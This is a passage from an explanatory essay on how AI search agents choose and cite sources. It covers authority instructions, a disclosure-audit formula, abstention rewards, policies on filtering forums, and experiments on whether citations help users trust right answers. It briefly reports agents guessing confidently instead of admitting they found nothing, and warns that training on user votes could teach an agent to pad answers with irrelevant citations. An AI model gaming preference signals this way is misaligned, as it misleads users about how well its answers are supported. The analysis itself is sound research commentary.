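Developers can change an agent's instructions without retraining it. *DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its research agent to "prefer authoritative sources", such as peer-reviewed papers and reputable documentation, and to favour recent work in fast-moving fields. If evidence is thin or sources disagree, the agent should say so and explain what further evidence would settle the matter. Under these instructions, an answer based on a single source or written without cross-checking sources is insufficient.

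The same instructions require a comprehensive answer with detailed explanations. When a search finds only one weak page, the agent can't satisfy both demands, so it must either write a short answer that admits the gap or pad the answer with whatever it found. A developer who prefers the short answer should state explicitly that restraint in citing takes priority over comprehensiveness.

"Authoritative" must also be defined for each kind of question, since the seller is the right source for a dishwasher's price but not for whether the dishwasher rattles.

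How much such instructions help is uncertain, and in Schuster and colleagues' tests they were only a partial remedy for repeated claims. A developer can measure the effect by running the same questions with and without the instruction, then grading the cited sources without knowing which answers were produced with it.

### Telling the reader who is speaking

The agent can also name the kind of source in its answer. Credibility researchers distinguish what people presume about a type of source from what they have heard about a particular one. Few users have heard of @GrantedMortal7505, but most have some idea of how far to trust "one forum member". The phrase adds only a few words and helps them judge the source before they open the link. Like the reworded flu answer, it does not make up for evidence the agent left out.

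Sometimes the reader needs to know about the source's interests. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, set out a check for ties between a source and the thing it discusses. An auditor answers four questions with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *I*: is there a tie, such as ownership or payment?
- *A*: does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- *M*: does the tie affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
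- *D*: does the answer disclose the tie adequately?

The answer has left out something important if

*I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*) = 1

Suppose an agent recommends a dishwasher based on a review whose author earns a commission on each sale. The first three values are 1 and *D* is 0, so the product is 1 and the answer fails. If the agent discloses the commission, *D* becomes 1, the product falls to 0 and the citation can stay. The system can pass an answer, add context to it, send it to a human reviewer or withhold it.

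If the auditor can't answer one of the four questions, the case stays unresolved, even when the other answers would settle it. This rule resolves only 16 of the 81 possible combinations of yes, no and unknown. A looser rule that cleared a case as soon as one condition failed would resolve 66.

Zhou and colleagues note that it remains uncertain who posts in online communities and whether they are acting together. Under the strict rule, an agent that gives product advice from owners' posts could therefore have to send most of its answers to a reviewer. The looser rule would help only where the answer does not adopt the poster's claim, where the tie would not matter, or where the answer already discloses the tie.

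So far the check is only a specification. Zhou and colleagues showed that their program follows its own rules on invented records, but they do not claim that it can detect ties on real pages or improve answers.

### Looking for evidence against the claim

None of these methods makes the agent search for pages it missed. Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both proposed debate, in which one model argues for a claim and another looks for evidence against it, but neither team tested this with its system.

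In the flu example, the first model would quote the amoxicillin post. The second would search for whether antibiotics work against viruses, and would probably find a health service's page. A rater could decide much more easily after seeing both sources than after seeing only the post. Debate could therefore reduce cherry-picking in training, and an agent could run a similar opposing search before it answers a user.

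Searching for opposing evidence takes at least one more search for each disputed claim. Anthropic estimates that a single fact typically takes one to three searches and that comparisons can take ten or more. Developers can cap the number of searches, and failed searches count towards the cap, so a cap of one or two may leave none for opposing evidence. For questions that need several sources, OpenAI's *Web search* guide recommends a reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can refine its searches as it reads and so could look for opposing evidence, though it may not.

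A search for counterevidence can also mislead. Menick and colleagues suggested using debate to establish negative claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, and accepting the claim if the opponent finds nothing against it. This works only where somebody would have published the counterevidence. An opponent might find no page denying that Red Bull gives people wings, for example.

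On contested subjects, even a true claim has pages against it. An agent that gave a vaccine rumour and a large clinical trial equal space would leave the user worse informed. The agent has to judge the opposing page by the same standard as the first. In the recent tests with planted hypotheses, some models opened contrary pages and still gave the wrong answer.

### Leaving out the evidence

An agent can reply without evidence if its search finds nothing good. Sparrow could do this because it reranked candidate replies, some of which involved no search.

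Before showing raters any reply, Glaese and colleagues asked them whether the agent should search. Sparrow's choice of whether to show evidence matched the raters' view on about 90% of 631 turns. This is impressive for a system that learned only from which replies people preferred, but the researchers had added 100 conversational questions to the test, and small talk is easy to recognize as needing no citation. When raters did want evidence, Sparrow supplied it 84% of the time.

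In 7% of cases, raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. In about half of these, they decided after reading the reply that it didn't need any. Glaese and colleagues found three common explanations for the rest: Sparrow had rightly declined to answer a question, for example about medicine; all the search results were poor, so a reply without a search was chosen; or the rater had made a mistake.

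If an agent drops poor search results, a weak page cannot make its answer seem more trustworthy. However, the agent still answers, now from its training alone, and the user cannot tell whether it thought evidence was unnecessary or looked for it and failed. The agent should therefore tell the user that it searched and found nothing reliable.

### Declining to answer

GopherCite could also decline to answer, and raising the threshold for its reward model's score made it decline more often. Using that score to choose which questions to decline worked better than using the probability the language model gave to its own answer.

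When GopherCite answered about 70% of questions and declined the rest, the share of its answers that raters found supported and plausible rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. Those percentages exclude the declined questions. For every 100 questions, the results are roughly as follows:

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad answers, answering everything | 80 and 20 | 67 and 33 |
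| Good and bad answers, answering 70 | 63 and 7 | 56 and 14 |
| Good answers lost | 17 | 11 |
| Bad answers avoided | 13 | 19 |

When GopherCite declined to answer questions from Natural Questions, it withheld more good answers than bad ones. On ELI5, where it made more mistakes, declining lost fewer good answers for each bad one it avoided. An answer counted as good if it was supported and plausible, so the threshold for declining would not reliably stop GopherCite from answering "wings" to the question about Red Bull.

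Current agents seldom decline to answer on their own. Most of the search tools in the Tow Center's test guessed when they could not find an article, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that search made models less likely to decline questions with no answer. Training may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues give zero reward for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so an agent loses nothing by guessing. A refusal makes no claim that cites a page, so it would presumably fail the first question in Zhao and colleagues' scheme and get the lowest label.

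A better reward would make a wrong answer worse than no answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, an agent that has a probability *p* of being right should answer only when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 1 and the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, it should be at least 91% sure.

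### Choosing a policy

Whether a developer should restrict an agent from citing forums depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose an agent gets 100 questions and can find answers to 40 of them only on forums. The developer can let it cite anything, block forums, or let it cite a forum only when its confidence is above a threshold.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right, as a share of answers given |
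|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82 | 18 | 0 | 82% |
| Block forums | 57 | 3 | 40 | 95% |
| Selective threshold | 77 | 7 | 16 | 92% |

All three policies give the same results on the 60 questions that other sites can answer, with 57 right and 3 wrong. On the other 40, the agent gets 25 right and 15 wrong without a filter. The threshold makes it decline 16 of these, which removes 11 wrong answers and 5 right ones. The block removes all 15 wrong answers but also all 25 right ones.

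The block looks best in the last column, but that column excludes the unanswered questions. With the same points as before, the three policies score as follows.

| Policy | Score | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82 − 18*c* | 64 | −98 |
| Block forums | 57 − 3*c* | 54 | 27 |
| Selective threshold | 77 − 7*c* | 70 | 7 |

Having no filter is best when *c* is below about 0.45, as it might be for film suggestions. The selective threshold is best from there up to 5, and the block is best above 5.

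Product advice usually falls in the middle range. A bad dishwasher is expensive and annoying, but the buyer can often return it, and owners' reports are too useful to exclude. A selective threshold suits these questions, provided the agent says that the reports come from owners and checks for commercial ties where it can.

Advice on whether a treatment works or is safe belongs at the top of the range, because a wrong answer could lead someone to take a useless drug or delay seeing a doctor. That can easily do more than five times as much harm as a right answer does good, so blocking forums is the better policy for these questions. Google did something similar after the rocks and glue answers, when it limited user-generated content where it could mislead. For questions about what an illness or a side effect feels like, where mistakes usually do less harm, the agent can use a selective threshold.

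The block in this example works only because the agent declines to answer when it has no forum to cite. If it guessed at all 40 questions from memory and got half of them right, it would get 77 right and 23 wrong overall, which is worse than with no filter. A developer who blocks forums therefore has to test whether the agent now declines or answers without them.

Users who get no answer may also find the forum on their own. If they all read the same threads and believed what the unfiltered agent would have told them, the total would return to 82 right and 18 wrong. A bare "I don't know" is therefore a poor reply to a medical question. The agent should explain that it found only personal accounts, which can't show whether the treatment works, and suggest asking a pharmacist or a doctor.

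## Whether citations lead users to trust the right answers

Some of an agent's answers will be wrong however carefully its developer restrains it, so users need citations that help them tell which ones. Citations that make people believe every answer more persuade them without helping them do this.

### A test with four numbers

To measure whether citations lead users to trust the right answers, a researcher needs answers already known to be right or wrong. Some people see the answers with citations and others see them without. Good citations might produce results like these invented ones.

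| Users who believe the answer | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers | 50% | 30% |

What matters is the gap between the two rows:

benefit = (right − wrong, with citations) − (right − wrong, without citations)

Here the gap grows from 20 points to 55, a benefit of 35 points. If belief in wrong answers had instead risen from 50% to 65%, the gap would have stayed at 20 points and the benefit would have been zero.

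Users' average accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, and count a user as correct for believing a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Without citations, users are correct 66% of the time. Citations that only persuade raise this to 75%, because most of the answers they make people believe are right. A reassuring logo could have the same effect. But users who get a wrong answer are worse off, since 65% of them now believe it. Citations that also help users reject wrong answers raise average accuracy to 82%.

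### Early signs

Glaese and colleagues reported that raters found Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of dialogues, compared with 54% for the baseline without search. This doesn't show that raters trusted the right answers, because the figure would also have risen if Sparrow's evidence had made its false replies more convincing. Nakano and colleagues had earlier warned that users might over-rely on WebGPT, but they didn't measure whether users did.

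In their 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues found that the systems with the most precise citations seemed the least useful to raters, with a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would mean usefulness fell in a perfectly straight line as precision rose. But they compared only four systems. If precision and usefulness were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still occur about 4% of the time with four systems, and more often if researchers compared several pairs of measures.

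Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying, as seen in Bing Chat, which makes citations precise but answers less useful. Developers who judge an agent by user ratings alone can still be misled, because those ratings may go up as the citations get worse.

### What a citation adds to trust

Two experiments measured trust with and without citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any topic. ChatGPT wrote answers of up to three sentences, and each participant saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants got pages that a Google search had matched to the answer, while others got random pages from other people's questions.

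On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the four extra citations added almost nothing. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence is thin. Their analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The gap in trust between relevant and random citations is also puzzling. Participants saw only a bracketed number unless they hovered over it to reveal the page's address, which they did for about 10% of the answers with citations. For the other 90%, they couldn't tell whether the citation was relevant. Much of the gap may therefore be a chance difference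 between the two groups of people.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The wording was the same for everyone, but only one group saw reference links. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

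Reference links raised the score by 0.09 points, or 1.5% of the scale's range. The effect was larger for people without a college degree. Swapping in a broken or irrelevant link made no significant difference, but the researchers changed only one link in an answer, so someone who opened a different one would have found nothing wrong.

Li and Aral didn't design their experiment to compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't provide the four numbers. But two of Google's nine answers happened to contain errors. The answer on how governments fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Reference links significantly raised trust in that answer. They had no significant effect on trust in the other flawed answer, which misreported the age range for a vaccine booster. The inflation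 answer is only one case, but it shows that a link can make people trust a mistake more even when the link itself reveals the mistake.

### Votes for more citations

Real users' choices are consistent with this. *Search Arena* collected 12,652 votes comparing pairs of anonymous agents in spring 2025 and estimated how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning. In its model, each feature has a coefficient β, and one more unit of the feature on the study's normalised scale multiplies the odds of winning by e^β.

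The number of citations had a β of 0.209, so an answer with one unit more would win about 55% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Length had a stronger effect, with a β of 0.334. The link between citations and winning was strongest for questions that asked for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical instructions.

The developers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on users' votes. Training an agent on these votes could teach it to pad its answers with irrelevant links.

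These are correlations. Answers with many citations may also cover more of the topic, and people may have voted for them for that reason. Votes also don't measure belief, since someone can prefer an answer and still doubt it.

### Whether users react to forums

*Search Arena* also found that, with the number of citations held constant, users slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms and blogs (0.061) and social media (0.057). They slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071).

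The community category includes Reddit and Quora, but also Substack, Medium and any site with "blog" in its address, so the result is not specific to forums. The effect is also tiny, since a coefficient of 0.061 raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 51.5%. The developers read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles were too broad for the question or out of date for recent events. Users may have responded to how well the answer fitted the question and paid little attention to which site it cited.

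Researchers could easily test this by showing people the same answer about antibiotics and flu, with a link to a Reddit thread for half of them and to a health service for the other half, then doing the same with an answer about a rattling dishwasher. Sensible users would trust the forum less on antibiotics and perhaps more on the dishwasher. If users trusted both sources equally on both questions, naming the source would not be enough to protect them from a bad one.

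### Doctors given right and wrong advice

The study closest to the four-number test comes from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They marked whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

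The most informative cases are those in which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | Doctor saw no supporting source | Doctor saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor gave up the right answer | 8% (2 of 25) | 65% (15 of 23) |

Both rows rise steeply, which suggests that the sources persuaded doctors. When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, doctors followed good advice much more often, but they also gave up most of their own right answers when the advice was bad.

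The sources did, however, help separate good advice from bad at an earlier stage. In these cases, doctors saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Relying on apparent support was therefore reasonable, and it gained the doctors 93 right answers and lost them 15. The remaining danger is a wrong answer that a source seems to support, as in the flu example.

Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, so the experiment can't show how much the sources changed the doctors' minds. The doctors also judged for themselves whether the sources supported the answer, and those who already found it convincing may have been quicker to say they did. That would produce the same table even if the sources had no influence. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Still, these doctors were specialists who had been told to examine every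 source, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about a rash.

### How often people open the sources

Participants in Ding and colleagues' laboratory experiment rarely checked citations. Of those who had citations, 42% looked at the address of at least one, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers. They had less trust in the answers they checked, which could mean that checking exposed weak citations or that people checked the answers they already doubted.

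*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) asked 394 people to research a policy debate, such as whether the US should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. The study compared four ways of showing sources with an interface that showed none. Most participants never clicked on a source, and the average number of clicks per session ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, depending on the display.

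*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), a follow-up, gave 372 people more reason to check sources by requiring them to watch a video on how to use the sources and to cite at least four in their essays. The agent showed each participant about 26 citations. On average, participants cited between five and six sources but opened sources only 1.2 to 4.5 times, depending on the version of the interface. Most of them evidently relied on the title, the site's name and the short extract.

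Paid participants with no stake in the answer may check less than a patient deciding whether to take a drug. But they knew researchers were watching, and the interface encouraged them to check.

The four-number test is hard for citations to pass when few users check them. Suppose 10% of users check the citation on a wrong answer and become less likely to believe the answer, while the other 90% become slightly more likely to believe it because it has a link. Overall belief falls only if the average drop among checkers is more than nine times the average rise among non-checkers. If seeing a link adds 5 points, checking it has to subtract more than 45. A dead link or an obvious joke might lower belief that much, but a sincere forum post probably would not.

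### Displays that help people judge

If few people open the cited page, a designer can show more of its evidence in the answer itself. Current systems do little of this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a 2026 study of nine conversational systems, examined 1,517 references and concluded that current designs often leave them as "static decorations".

The evidence is strongest for quotations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers, some with known errors, against a document. Some people had the full document, some had passages that a simple search tool had picked from it, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged the answers about as well as people with the full document, and faster. People with the explanations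 were also fast, but they relied on the explanations too much and made more mistakes. Long answers could make this worse.

Designers should therefore show users the passage and be wary of adding a model's assurance that the passage supports the claim. However, a separate tool chose the passages in that experiment, and an agent that chooses its own quotations can cherry-pick them.

Where the sources appear on the screen seems to matter less. In a follow-up, He and Liu compared a collapsible list, cards that appear under the mouse, a list below the answer and a sidebar that lines up each source with its citation. The display had no significant effect on trust. The sidebar helped people combine sources in their essays, but only when the agent showed many citations. Its score for this started 1.53 points below the collapsible list's, and the gap shrank by 0.07 with each citation, so the two would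 be equal at about 22 citations. A language model graded the essays, and the topics were matters of opinion, so better essays don't mean that people believed more true things.

In the earlier study, the sidebar also shifted participants' agreement with the policy more than showing no sources did. Because the debate has no settled answer, nobody can say whether this shift was learning or persuasion.

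Marking uncertainty can lower trust, which is useful if users trust wrong answers less as a result. Li and Aral used green to highlight statements with valid references and orange for statements where they had found conflicting evidence online. One version showed both colours and the other showed only orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, nearly twice as much as references raised it.

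Li and Aral report that both versions lowered trust, but the orange-only version scored 0.34 points below the two-colour one. If each version supplied about half of the ratings, the two-colour version seems to have left trust almost the same as it was without highlighting. That is encouraging, since users who see both colours may be balancing the doubtful statements against the sound ones. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether they doubted the orange statements and still believed the green ones.

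A general explanation of how AI search works, including its limitations, did not affect average trust. Users learn from general warnings that some answers are wrong, but the warnings don't help them work out which.

The effect of source labels is less clear. All four of He and Liu's displays gave the site's name, so comparing them can't show what difference the name makes. A designer who adds a label such as "one forum member" should test whether it lowers belief in wrong answers more than in right ones.

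### Citations for people who do check

Defenders of citations can reply that ordinary users are not the only readers. WebGPT's raters were paid to check references, and the journalists in the European Broadcasting Union's study checked answers about their own organisations' work. Some professionals also check routinely. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey of people who write research papers, in which 58 of 75 respondents said that they always verify an AI tool's reference elsewhere, even if it looks perfect. People tend to overstate their own diligence, but researchers do risk their reputations if they cite a paper that does not exist.

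One user who checks a citation can also protect many others who don't. For example, the link in Google's answer about eating rocks led to the satirical article behind it. Without sources, it would have been harder to tell whether the model had invented the advice or found it on a page, and those two faults need different fixes.

This is a strong argument for recording citations but a weaker one for displaying them prominently, because auditors can work from a log that users never see. If visible links mostly persuade people, a developer could keep full records for auditors and show users fewer, more informative citations. Hiding citations altogether would be a mistake, because the minority of users who check them would lose their only evidence, and outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs.

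Other people's checking also protects users unevenly. Millions of people may see the same answer to a popular search, so somebody will probably check it, but only one person reads an agent's answer about their own symptoms. Auditors may later find that the agent cites poor sources on such questions, and the developer may correct it, but that would be too late for the man with flu who has already taken the amoxicillin.
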